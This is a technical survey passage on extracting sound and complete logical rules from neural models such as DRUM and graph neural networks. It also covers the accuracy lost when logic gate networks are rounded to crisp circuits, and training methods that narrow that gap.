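At best, the rules account for about one prediction in 16. A lower γ would recover more predictions, but without the guarantee of soundness.

### Models that cannot count

One solution is to change the model instead of the extraction method. Tena Cucala and colleagues replace every sum in Neural-LP with a maximum. In the new model, max-Neural-LP, a fact's score is the highest weight of any chain that matches at least once, so two infected contacts count for no more than one.

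The usual extraction method is then faithful if γ equals β. The soundness proof works as before. To prove completeness, suppose the model predicts a fact. The fact's score is above β and equals the weight of a single matching chain, so the method keeps that chain as a rule, and the rule derives the fact.

Wang and colleagues made two restricted versions of DRUM:

- **MMDRUM** takes the maximum everywhere, including across sub-models.
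- **SMDRUM** takes the maximum within each sub-model but adds up the results of the sub-models.

SMDRUM can combine different chains. If one sub-model gives 0.4 to "a symptom indicates the disease", another gives 0.4 to "a contact has the disease", and β is 0.6, the model predicts the disease only when both hold. Ordinary Datalog can express this as one rule with both chains in its body, a form that MMDRUM cannot learn. In one such rule from the NELL data, a person works for an organization if the person leads it and the organization hired that person.

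The next table shows the mean accuracy, in percent, for each group of datasets. Family is a single dataset about relatives, which only the DRUM study used. The two studies trained and tested their models differently, so accuracies are comparable only within the same study.

| Datasets | Neural-LP | max-Neural-LP | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase (4) | 51.3 | 54.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
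| NELL (4) | 50.3 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 65.2 |
| WordNet (4) | 37.5 | 25.8 | 75.3 | 66.6 | 58.1 |
| Family | – | – | 90.2 | 90.4 | 93.1 |

Tena Cucala and colleagues conclude that max-Neural-LP performs on a par with Neural-LP. The models' mean accuracies across all 12 datasets are close, at 45.8% and 46.4%, but half of the test facts were true and half false, so guessing would have scored 50%. The false facts were hard to reject because they linked things close together in the graph, and many of the true ones linked things too far apart for either model to connect. Similar scores from two weak models are not strong evidence that counting is unnecessary. On two of the WordNet datasets, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, although F1 rose on both.

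The loss of accuracy is clearer for DRUM. Over all 13 datasets, mean accuracy fell from 70.1% for DRUM to 65.9% for SMDRUM and 61.6% for MMDRUM. The largest loss was on the first NELL dataset, where DRUM scored 87.0%, SMDRUM 84.0% and MMDRUM 59.5%. Most of that loss came from the inability to combine chains rather than to count. On Family, MMDRUM, the simplest model, was the most accurate of the three. Wang and colleagues suspect that SMDRUM overfitted there, because many of its extra rules were irrelevant.

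Extracting MMDRUM's rules took at most about ten seconds on any of the 12 datasets. Full extraction is much slower for SMDRUM because the algorithm must try combinations of chains. With three sub-models and three steps, extraction was still running after three hours on the smallest Freebase dataset.

### Rules that can count

The other solution is to keep the model and use a richer language for the rules. If a rule can state that two variables stand for different things, it can count. Wang and colleagues call such rules multipath rules. The flu model is equivalent to this one:

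diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z₁), diagnose(Z₁, Y), contact(X, Z₂), diagnose(Z₂, Y), Z₁ ≠ Z₂

The rule relies on the assumption that different names always refer to different people. Replacing "Carol" with "Bob" now correctly stops the rule from firing.

A dataset may contain any number of matches, but a finite set of rules is still enough. If a chain has weight w, then ⌊β/w⌋ + 1 matches push the score above β whatever else is true, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Further matches make no difference to the prediction. With β = 1 and two chains of weights 0.4 and 0.3, the model predicts the fact in any of these cases:

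- three matches of the first chain
- two of the first and one of the second
- one of the first and three of the second
- four of the second

Each case becomes one rule. Wang and colleagues prove that an algorithm going through all such combinations produces a faithful program for any DRUM model.

The rules can be long. A chain with a weight of 0.008 and a β of 0.5 needs 63 matches. If the chain has two steps, the rule has 126 conditions and 1,953 inequalities, one for each pair of matches.

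The number of combinations is a bigger problem. The smallest Freebase dataset has 180 relations, which DRUM can follow in either direction, so there are 129,960 chains of one or two steps for each relation the model predicts. Even if the algorithm only considered whether each chain matched, there would be 2 to the power of 129,960 combinations. Wang and colleagues did not run the algorithm on their benchmarks.

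Instead, they used an algorithm that explains the model's predictions on one dataset. For each predicted fact, it finds all the paths between the two things, counts the paths of each kind, and writes a multipath rule that requires those counts. It caps each count at the number that would be enough by itself to produce the prediction. For instance, if Alice has five infected contacts, the rule requires only two.

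These rules are sound on every dataset, because the model's score is above β whenever the required paths exist. They are complete only for the dataset that produced them. If new facts lead the model to make new predictions, the rules may not cover them until someone runs the algorithm again.

Extraction took less than 21 seconds on every benchmark except the first NELL dataset, where it took less than three minutes. A few entities in that dataset had very many links, so the algorithm had to go through as many as 1.5 million paths. Wang and colleagues warn that the rules may be hard to interpret because they have so many conditions.

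### Graph neural networks with negative weights

Later work studies the same questions for graph neural networks, which are more commonly used to predict missing facts. Each node has a list of numbers. In each layer, the node combines its numbers with its neighbours', using different weights for different relations. After the last layer, the network compares each number with a threshold to determine which facts to predict.

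If all the weights are non-negative, these networks behave much like the models above. Those that take the maximum over neighbours have faithful Datalog programs, and those that can also take sums have faithful programs with inequalities, according to the summary of earlier work in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024).

The R-GCNs in their own study add up values from neighbouring nodes and can have negative weights, so a new fact can remove a prediction. Suppose a network scores flu as the number of infected contacts minus 0.1 for each vaccinated contact, with a threshold of 0.5. The rule "anyone with an infected contact has flu" is unsound, because six vaccinated contacts lower the score from 1 to 0.4. Even if the rule requires ten infected contacts, enough vaccinated contacts can outweigh them. A Datalog rule without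 negation cannot exclude additional vaccinated contacts, so no such rule for flu is sound.

Morris and colleagues looked for this weakness in trained networks by searching for groups of neighbours that lower an output and could appear in the data any number of times. They found such groups for every output of every R-GCN trained in the standard way, so these networks had no sound Datalog rules.

Some of the training data came from simple rules, such as "if R holds between two things, so does S". On one of these datasets, the R-GCN was 99.66% accurate, but none of the rules that produced the data was sound for it. The counterexamples may need far more neighbours than real data contain, so the result doesn't show that the rules and the network often disagree in practice.

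Setting negative weights to zero after each training step restored sound rules. On the same dataset, accuracy was 99.67%, and 98% of the rules behind the data were sound for the network. Accuracy also rose on three standard benchmarks, including from 60.4% to 91.9% on NELL.

The restriction does harm when the data contain real exceptions. For another dataset, the researchers used some ordinary rules and some with a negated condition, such as "if R holds and S does not, then T holds". They also tried a compromise that sets small weights to zero until a chosen share of the outputs can no longer fall when someone adds facts:

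| Outputs that new facts cannot lower | Accuracy | Ordinary rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| All (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% |

### Graph neural networks that take averages

Many graph neural networks average the features of a node's neighbours instead of adding them up. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, show that such a network can learn to predict a fact when at least half of a node's neighbours have some property. Even first-order logic, which allows negation and statements about all of a node's neighbours, cannot define this condition. Inequalities between variables let a formula count up to a fixed number, but not compare two numbers that can both grow without limit.

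Averages also cause problems when no weight is negative, because each new neighbour without the property lowers the average. Suppose the rule "anyone with an infected contact has flu" is sound for such a network. The network must then predict flu even for someone with one infected contact and a million healthy ones, whose average is almost the same as if no contact were infected. It must therefore also predict flu for someone whose only contact is healthy, so the simpler rule "anyone with a contact has flu" is sound too.

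Morris and Horrocks prove a general version of this result for a broad class of rules that new facts cannot overturn. For every sound rule in this class, there are simpler sound rules that cover it and mention only the node's own properties and whether it has neighbours of certain kinds. The proof assumes that a score exactly at the threshold counts as a prediction. With a strict threshold, the results are entirely different.

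They can still give a sound rule for any single prediction. The rule describes the node's surroundings out to the distance the network covers, and it limits the number of neighbours so that extra ones can't dilute the average. On a dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Simpler rules were enough for all but 22 of about 1,990 correct predictions.

Some of the simpler rules were absurd. The networks had an average of two sound rules with no conditions on the university data, and 29 on a Freebase dataset. One of the university rules was that everything is a publication. Publications in that dataset have no incoming links, and the network had learned to predict "publication" for nodes without any. Because the weights are non-negative, adding links or properties can never lower a node's score, so the network predicts that everything else is a publication too. This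 problem could not be seen from the network's accuracy on the test data, which was 91.5%.

On other datasets, the researchers found almost no sound rules of the simpler kind. One of these datasets came from rules that say a relation holds in both directions. All of those rules were sound for networks that add up their neighbours, if the weights were non-negative. Morris and Horrocks therefore suggest using sums or maximums instead of averages when provable soundness matters.

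## Logic gate networks: why confident choices can still round badly

Some DRUM models have no equivalent Datalog program. Logic gate networks, however, take yes-or-no inputs, so some circuit of ordinary gates always gives the same answers as the soft model, though it may need more gates than the model has nodes. The usual conversion keeps the network's shape and picks the most probable gate at each node. This rounding can erase the network's whole output even when every node has 99% of its probability on one gate, although researchers have often treated high probabilities as a sign that the step is safe.

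### How a node works

Petersen and colleagues designed these networks for speed. To classify a picture, they first turn it into yes-or-no values, such as whether the red in a certain pixel is above 0.5. Each node takes two values from the layer before it. The wiring is random and never changes, so a node learns only which gate to apply. (Some later designs also learn the wiring, and *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) gives every gate direct access to the original input.)

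Two yes-or-no inputs have four possible combinations, and a gate outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (exactly one input is true), "always 0", "always 1" and pass-through gates, which copy one input and ignore the other. Suppose that during training a node has the inputs a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, and only three gates have any probability:

| Gate | Soft formula | Result | Probability |
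|---|---|---|---|
| OR | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.7 |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| AND | ab | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The node outputs the weighted average, 0.7 · 0.92 + 0.2 · 0.74 + 0.1 · 0.18 = 0.81. After training, argmax selection keeps only OR.

The last layer has many nodes for each class, for example 100 for each of ten digits. The network adds up the outputs in each group and predicts the digit with the highest total. After rounding, each total is the number of nodes in that group that output 1.

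These formulas use the product connectives, which can give the wrong answer when soft values are rounded. Here, though, soft values come only from undecided nodes, because the inputs are exactly 0 or 1 and every formula matches its gate's truth table on those values. Once each node has a single gate, every value in the network is 0 or 1, so any loss comes from the choice of gates.

### The likeliest gate and the closest gate

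Argmax selection can fail at a single node. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, give the example of a node with a probability of 0.4 for "copy a", 0.3 for "copy b" and 0.3 for OR:

| a | b | Node's output | Output, rounded | Copy a | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

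The node behaves most like OR, but argmax keeps "copy a". The three gates give the same output on some inputs, where their probabilities add up, but argmax compares each gate's probability separately.

Rüttgers and colleagues replace the 16 probabilities with four numbers, one for each row of the truth table, and round each number separately. This always gives the gate closest to the node. They compared the two designs on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. In convolutional networks with five times the usual depth, the new design's crisp accuracy was more than 1.3 times that of the old one. The soft networks' accuracy differed by only a few percent, so Rüttgers and colleagues attribute most of the difference to rounding.

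When a node is confident, meaning one gate has more than half the probability, the other gates together can't outweigh that gate on any yes-or-no input, so the most likely gate is also the closest match to the trained node. This seems to support the idea that rounding is safe once every node is confident.

### The gap shrinks as nodes settle

Experiments also suggest that networks round more safely when their gate choices are confident. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) built networks from trees of seven gates. Each tree takes eight inputs from a 3-by-3 patch of the image, and the network applies the same tree at every position. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The accuracy gap between the soft and crisp versions was substantial early in training and very small towards the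 end. They explain that the network first learns a smooth mixture, with much uncertainty at each node, and later settles on definite gates.

Yousefi and colleagues used entropy to measure how far each node had settled on one gate. In a standard 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, 49.81% of the nodes, many of them in the early layers, had about as much entropy after training as newly initialized nodes. When the researchers added random noise to the choice of gates during training, this share fell to zero and the gap shrank by 98%. But the noise also changes how the network learns, so the result doesn't show that greater confidence alone narrowed the gap.

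Nodes can also be confident before any training. In the 2024 networks, every node starts with a probability of about 90% for "copy a", so that signals and gradients can pass through many layers. Without this initialization, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.99% to 76.18% in one of the larger networks.

Rounding can reduce accuracy even after most nodes have settled. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, call a node dominated if one option has at least 95% of its probability. They found that most nodes were dominated after training, often more than 90% of them, but that rounding the whole network at once still lowered its accuracy. The remaining undecided nodes could be the cause, but rounding can also lower accuracy in a network that has none.

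### A thousand confident nodes

Gerlach proves that confidence at every node doesn't guarantee a good crisp network. The proof uses a network that can have any number of nodes. In a version with 1,000 nodes, each node has a probability of 99% for "always 0" and 1% for "always 1". The network adds up the nodes' outputs, and the right total is 10.

- In the soft network, each node outputs 0.01, so the total is exactly 10.
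- Argmax selection keeps "always 0" at every node, so the total is 0.
- If ten nodes were "always 1" and the other 990 "always 0", the crisp total would be 10.

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose those ten nodes, and argmax produces none of them. Rounding changes each node's output by only 0.01, but all 1,000 changes go in the same direction, so they add up instead of largely cancelling out.

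Checking the nodes one by one would not reveal the problem. Each node's entropy is about 2% of the maximum, and each easily meets Wang and colleagues' standard for a dominated node. The four-number design of Rüttgers and colleagues doesn't help either, because all four numbers would be 0.01 and round to 0.

Drawing each gate at random according to its probabilities would work better here. The total would be 10 on average, and exactly 10 about one time in eight. Argmax selects the single most probable network, but that network's probability is only about 1 in 23,000.

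Greater confidence doesn't solve the problem if the number of nodes grows too. With a million nodes, each could have a probability of 99.999% for "always 0", and rounding would still reduce the total from 10 to 0. The general proof gives each of N nodes a probability of m/N for "always 1", where N is more than 2m. As N grows, every node's uncertainty approaches zero, but the rounded network's excess loss stays the same. The soft network in this construction is already the best possible one, so better training would not help.

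The example is artificial because the network's output doesn't depend on its input. The theorem shows that confident choices can still round badly, but it doesn't show that this happens often in trained networks. Image classifiers also add up many outputs, but they compare the totals for different classes. In one of the networks Gerlach tested, each class has 8,000 output nodes, so a drop of 0.01 at every node would take 80 votes from a class. If every class lost 80 votes, the answer would stay the same, because rounding changes the answer only if the right class loses enough votes relative to a rival.

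### Gaps in training, relaxation and rounding

The discretization gap doesn't show how much worse the rounded network is than the best crisp network of the same design. Gerlach calls this difference in expected loss the discrete optimality gap and splits it into three parts:

- **Training gap:** the trained soft network's loss minus the best possible soft network's loss. It is never negative.
- **Relaxation gap:** the best soft network's loss minus the best crisp network's loss. It is never positive, because every crisp network is also a soft network with all the probability on one gate at each node.
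- **Discretization gap:** the rounded network's loss minus the trained soft network's loss. It can have either sign.

The table shows this for two cases. The first is based on one of Gerlach's examples, in which the right answer is 1 64% of the time and 0 otherwise. If the 1,000-node network multiplies its total by 0.064, it outputs 0.64, which gives the lowest possible squared error. The numbers for the undertrained network are invented.

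| | 1,000-node network | Undertrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the best soft network | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Loss of the trained soft network | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Loss of the best crisp network | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Loss of the rounded network | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Training gap | 0 | 0.10 |
| Relaxation gap | 0 | −0.05 |
| Discretization gap | 0.41 | 0 |
| Discrete optimality gap | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The undertrained network loses nothing when it is rounded, but a better crisp network exists. A discretization gap of zero therefore means only that the crisp network is as good as the soft network it came from. Networks that already use crisp gates during training can likewise have no discretization gap and still be poorly trained.

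Nobody can measure the discrete optimality gap of a large network directly, because 291,000 nodes allow 16^291,000 ways to choose the gates. But if researchers find a better crisp network, the gap is at least as large as the improvement.

### Estimating the harm from one choice

Gerlach describes an ideal method that chooses the gates one node at a time. For each candidate gate, it averages the loss over all the ways to fill in the remaining nodes, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the gate with the lowest average. The finished network's loss is no higher than the average loss of networks drawn at random from the same probabilities. In the 1,000-node example, this method would choose "always 1" for about one node in every hundred and reach a total of exactly 10.

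Real networks have far too many possible completions for this. Gerlach therefore leaves the remaining nodes soft and uses a first-order estimate, which multiplies two numbers and averages the result over the data:

estimated change in loss = (slope of the loss with respect to the node's output) × (gate's output − node's current output).

Ordinary training already computes the slope, so the estimate takes little extra computation. To test it, Gerlach fixed single nodes to their most likely gates, left the rest of the network soft, and measured how the loss changed. The tests used two kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The compact networks follow Wang and colleagues' design, and the tree networks follow Petersen and colleagues' 2024 design.

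The table shows how well two quantities predicted the measured change. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted order of the nodes matched the measured order, and 0 means that the two orders were uncorrelated. The last column covers a different test, in which Gerlach fixed each node to the gate with the lowest estimated loss.

| Network and layer | Entropy, likeliest gate | Estimate, likeliest gate | Estimate, gate with lowest estimate |
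|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.58 |
| Compact, 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | −0.63 |
| Compact, 3 | 0.28 | 0.87 | −0.30 |
| Compact, 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | −0.24 |
| Tree, 1 | 0.45 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| Tree, 2 | 0.26 | 0.77 | −0.29 |
| Tree, 3 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Tree, 4 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Entropy was a weak predictor everywhere and almost useless in the deepest convolutional layers. The first-order estimate was much better for the most likely gate. But when Gerlach used it to choose the gate, the correlation was negative in six of the eight layers, so choices with larger predicted improvements tended to turn out worse.

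The slope of the loss gives a reliable estimate of how the loss will change only for small changes in a node's output. Suppose a node outputs 0.97 and the loss is (output − 0.9)², which has a slope of 0.14 there. Replacing the node with a gate that outputs 1 raises the loss by an estimated 0.004, close to the actual increase of 0.005. A gate that outputs 0 is estimated to lower the loss by 0.136, but it actually raises it by 0.805. Choosing the gate with the lowest estimate favours large changes like this one, where the estimate is least reliable. In Gerlach's measurements, the most likely gate typically changed a node's output by about 0.002, while the gate with the lowest estimate changed it by about 0.65.

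Accounting for the curvature of the loss made the estimates more accurate, but they were still worse for larger changes. Gerlach also tried replacing the most likely gate only where the replacement would change the output very little. This seemed to help when the same images were used to choose and test the gates, but the advantage disappeared on separate images.

The high correlations for the most likely gate don't show that rounding the whole network is safe, because each test changed only one node. In the 1,000-node example, rounding one node changes the total from 10 to 9.99. The soft network already has the lowest possible loss, so the slope of the loss is zero and the estimate predicts no change for any node.

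### Fixing gates before training ends

If some gates become crisp during training, the rest of the network can adjust. In the 1,000-node example, fixing 500 nodes at 0 halves the total, and further training would restore it by raising the outputs of the other 500 from 0.01 to 0.02. As more nodes are fixed at 0, the remaining outputs have to rise further. When fewer than 20 nodes are left, each has to output more than 0.5, so argmax would start to choose "always 1".

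Wang and colleagues freeze one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input, and freeze each layer when its average entropy stops changing. Freezing more layers narrowed the discretization gap, but freezing all of them did not give the most accurate crisp network, probably because it left too little for later training to change. A well-tuned fixed schedule could do as well as one based on entropy.

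Gerlach compared several ways of freezing gates on CIFAR-10. Freezing began after 400,000 of 600,000 training steps in the compact networks and after 25,000 of 200,000 in the tree networks. The table gives the average test accuracy of the crisp networks, in percent:

| Method | Compact, small | Compact, medium | Tree, small | Tree, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round only at the end | 64.6 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
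| Freeze all nodes at once | 66.4 | 69.3 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Freeze nodes by first-order estimate | 66.3 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 71.3 |
| Freeze nodes by entropy | 64.1 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 |
| Freeze layers by entropy | 64.1 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 71.4 |

Freezing all nodes at once was 0.7 to 1.8 points more accurate than rounding at the end, so rounding at the end clearly did not produce the best crisp networks available. The 1.8-point difference, for the small compact network, is large compared with the variation between runs.

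The method based on the first-order estimate freezes a node to its most likely gate once the estimate has predicted a lower loss three times in a row. The estimate predicted the effect of single choices well, but the method had no consistent advantage over freezing everything at once. Gerlach suggests that exposing the network to crisp values during training matters most and that the exact schedule matters less, but the comparison doesn't test this directly.

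Freezing nodes by entropy was less accurate than freezing them by the estimate in all four networks, and on the small compact network it was no better than waiting until the end. In the compact networks, each of a node's 16 options has its own pair of inputs, and training keeps replacing options that have lost out. When Gerlach stopped these replacements at the start of freezing, the accuracy of freezing layers by entropy on the small compact network rose from 64.1% to 66.0%.

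### Crisp circuits too large to read

After rounding, a logic gate network is an ordinary circuit, but it is usually far too large for a person to read as rules. The smaller of two digit classifiers that Petersen and colleagues reported in 2022 has 48,000 gates, and their largest CIFAR-10 network from 2024 has 61 million. They value crisp gates for their speed, which lets a single processor core classify more than a million digits per second.

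Software can simplify the circuits without changing any answers by removing gates that don't affect the output and replacing pass-through gates with wires. This reduced one of the 2024 digit networks from 3.2 million gates to about 698,000. One of Wang and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-10 circuits still has about 27,000 gates after a similar step, and it classifies only 56.1% of the pictures correctly.

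Even one output can be hard to put into words. In a four-layer network that Petersen and colleagues examined, the most common gates in the last layer were XOR and its negation. A chain of XORs over ten inputs is true when an odd number of the inputs are true. Written as an OR of ANDs, it needs 512 ANDs with ten conditions each. In a classifier, each output is only one of hundreds or thousands of votes for a class.

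Petersen and colleagues used networks of only 72 to 144 gates for three classic logic puzzles with six attributes. A person might be able to work through a circuit of that size by hand, but only a computer can check what the gates do in the larger circuits used for image classifiers.

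## Training with crisp choices in the loop

Freezing some gates early lets the rest of a network adjust to them. Other methods change training from the start so that the final rounding alters less. Some push the soft model towards crisp values, and others compute the training error from the crisp choices, which can reduce the discretization gap to exactly zero.

### Penalties and falling temperatures

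The simplest method adds to the training error a penalty that is smallest when every weight is at one of its extremes. For weights between 0 and 1, one such penalty is λ · w(1 − w), where λ sets the strength. It is zero when w is 0 or 1 and largest when w is 0.5. In the half-trained houseplant model, it would push w₁ from 0.6 towards 1 and w₂ from 0.4 towards 0.

The penalty would push 0.6 toward 1 and 0.4 toward 0 even if both were random starting values, so a strong penalty early in training can lock in a guess. A weak penalty leaves weights between 0 and 1. At any strength, the rest of the training error still comes from the soft model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of ProxQuant, a penalty-based method for training networks with rounded weights, in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*. They say it cannot directly optimize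 the rounded network.

A system can also divide the raw weights by a temperature, τ, before applying the softmax, and lower τ as training goes on. This is called annealing. The father, mother and brother rules would then have these weights:

| Temperature | Father | Mother | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The raw weights are the same in every row, so a weight near 1 at a low temperature doesn't show that the system has learned to prefer the father rule.

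The cost is a loss of gradient. The slope of the soft output with respect to a rule's raw weight is

w · (g − output) / τ,

where w is the rule's softmax weight and g is the rule's own conclusion. When the example is a mother, the slope for the mother rule is about 0.25 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.0005 at 0.005, so training can hardly bring the rule back. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, calls this a dilemma, because a low temperature narrows the gap but cripples training. Annealing is a compromise that explores at high temperatures and commits at low ones, and the user has to find a schedule that works.

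### Annealed thresholds and rule order

*Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) presents NeuRules, a system that learns a list of rules in which the first rule that applies decides the answer. NeuRules anneals two kinds of choice at once. One rule it learned predicts heart disease in women aged 45.5 to 66.4 without chest pain, unless the rule above it applies.

The system has to learn the numbers in such conditions. It replaces the test a < x < b with

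1 / (1 + exp((a − x)/t) + exp((x − b)/t)),

where t is a temperature. Suppose the only limit is a = 0.5. A reading of 0.6 then makes the condition 0.73 true at t = 0.1 and 0.98 true at t = 0.025. A reading of 0.51 is still only 0.60 true at t = 0.025, so cases near a threshold are the last to become crisp.

NeuRules also gives each rule a priority, which it multiplies by how true the rule is. It then adds random noise and applies a softmax whose own temperature falls during training. At the end of training, it fixes the thresholds, keeps every condition with a positive weight and sorts the rules by priority.

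Xu and colleagues prove that choosing the rule with the largest product of truth value and priority gives the same answers as an ordinary rule list if every rule is exactly true or false and no two priorities are equal. Until both conditions hold, the two methods can differ. For example, a rule that is 0.4 true with a priority of 4 scores 1.6, which beats a fully true rule with a priority of 1.5, but a strict list would skip the 0.4 rule.

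Small weights may also make the soft rules disagree with the strict list. In NeuRules, a failed condition never brings a rule's value all the way to zero, which keeps gradients from vanishing. If the other conditions hold, the rule's value is ε / (w + ε), where w is the failed condition's weight and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.001, a failed condition with a weight of 0.1 gives the rule a value of about 0.01. A failed condition with a weight of 0.001 gives it a value of 0.5, even though the rule is false in the strict list.

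### Random binarization

The random rounding that MLLP uses during training, random binarization, forces the remaining weights to work alongside rounded ones.

Suppose the method rounds w₂ in the houseplant model from 0.4 to 0 and leaves w₁ at 0.6. For a plant with dry soil and drooping leaves, the output falls from 0.76 to 0.60. The right answer is "yes", so the error grows, and the gradient for w₁ changes from −0.29 to −0.8. Training raises w₁ almost three times as fast because drooping leaves no longer make up for its low value.

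*Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization* also explains that MLLP's weights can reach exactly 0 and 1 because training clips them after every update, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many networks instead keep weights in this range with a sigmoid function, which never quite reaches either end.

Because only some of the weights are crisp at a time, training doesn't test the complete rule set. Wang and Zhang's team, which includes the method's inventors, later concluded that the soft and crisp versions of large models inevitably differ. MLLP's losses on six of 12 datasets fit that conclusion.

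### Gradient grafting

Their next system, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), measures the error on the crisp model alone. For each training example, gradient grafting does the following:

1. It rounds all the rule weights at 0.5 and computes the crisp output.
2. It computes the slope of the loss at that crisp output.
3. It computes how the soft output would respond to a small change in each unrounded weight.
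4. It multiplies the two slopes and updates the unrounded weights.

Suppose the houseplant weights are w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.6, so the crisp rule is water ← drooping. In one training example, the soil is dry, the leaves are upright and the right answer is "yes". The crisp output is 0, so the slope of the squared error with respect to the output is −2. The soft output is w₁, which has a slope of 1 with respect to w₁. A step of size 0.1 therefore raises w₁ to 0.6, which rounds to 1, and the rules now give the right answer.

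If the same example comes up again, the crisp error is zero, so w₁ stays at 0.6. Ordinary training would keep raising it towards 1. Grafting can therefore leave the soft model far from crisp, but this doesn't affect RRL's predictions, because only training uses the soft version.

Wang and colleagues rejected the version of the straight-through estimator that computes gradients at the rounded weights. They report that, for RRL, these gradients contain no useful information in most cases. The product formula for AND shows how this can happen. If all weights and inputs are 0 or 1 and two of a rule's conditions fail, every weight has a zero gradient, because removing either condition alone would not make the rule true.

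In grafting, the soft slopes are a useful guide only if the soft and crisp outputs are close, but the difference between them grows from layer to layer. For deep models, Wang and colleagues therefore feed each soft layer the crisp outputs of the previous layer, so that each layer adds only its own rounding difference.

The finished RRL combines rules with a last layer of ordinary continuous weights, which adds up points from the rules and picks the class with the most. Readers have to take those weights into account as well as the rules. RRL draws random cut-points for each numerical column and learns which ones to use, rather than adjusting thresholds as NeuRules does.

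### The straight-through estimator

In logic gate networks, the straight-through estimator uses the most likely gate to compute a node's output and the whole mixture of gates to compute its gradient. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* gives a common way to program this:

output = soft output + constant(crisp output − soft output).

The sum equals the crisp output, but the software treats the second term as a constant, so the gradient is the soft output's gradient. This version computes the gradient at the unrounded weights, unlike the version that fails for RRL.

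Take the node with a probability of 0.4 for "copy a", 0.3 for "copy b" and 0.3 for OR. Let a be 0 and b be 1, and let the right answer be 1. The soft output is 0.6, which would round to the right answer. The crisp output is 0, because "copy a" is the most likely gate. With a step size of 0.5, one update gives these probabilities:

| Training | Copy a | Copy b | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
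| Soft | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Straight-through | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The straight-through update is 2.5 times as large as the soft update, because the crisp error is 1 and the soft error is 0.4. After one step, "copy a" is no longer the most likely gate.

*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) applies the same method to the wiring. The forward pass uses the connection with the largest weight, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the weighted mixture of connections.

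The drawback is that the gradient belongs to a different function from the one that produced the error, so it can point in the wrong direction. Crisp choices can also flip abruptly or settle too early. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) reports an example of early settling in its comparison of ways for a system to pick basic operations for Boolean functions. Straight-through training with noise got stuck on a poor choice at 88.5% accuracy, while soft choices with a falling temperature reached 100% within 100 steps.

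### Gumbel noise and the 98% reduction

Training can avoid settling early by occasionally trying other gates. Yousefi and colleagues add Gumbel noise to each node's 16 raw weights at every training step and use the gate with the highest result, so each gate is chosen in proportion to its probability. The backward pass uses a softmax of the noisy weights with temperature τ. After training, they remove the noise and select the gates by argmax.

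Their main tests used CIFAR-10 and networks with 256,000 nodes per layer. Rounding an ordinary network lowered accuracy by about 3%. The accuracy gap grew as they increased the depth from 6 to 12 layers, and it took longer to close during training. With noise and the straight-through estimator, the gap stayed small at every depth. They report that it shrank by 98%, which would turn a gap of 3 points into one of about 0.06.

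Each training step took about 5% longer, but the new network needed far fewer steps. It matched the ordinary network's best crisp accuracy 4.5 times as fast, although the ordinary network was still improving when the comparison reached its 48-hour limit.

On easier images, there was little to fix. Yousefi and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with six layers of 64,000 nodes. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent:

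| Dataset | Soft, new images | Crisp, new images | Gap, new images | Gap, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.33 | 98.16 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 97.14 | 97.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 90.37 | 90.00 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| EMNIST (letters) | 91.43 | 91.04 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.04 | 50.72 | 1.31 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.86 | 23.10 | 0.76 | 3.05 |

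The CIFAR-10 row shows why the gap should be measured on new data. Both versions classified every training image correctly, so they agreed on all of them, but they disagreed on more than 1% of the new images.

Yousefi and colleagues also tested noise without the straight-through estimator, so that each node output a noisy mixture of gates. Noise alone affected both training speed and the gap. Adding the estimator slowed training slightly but reduced the gap further.

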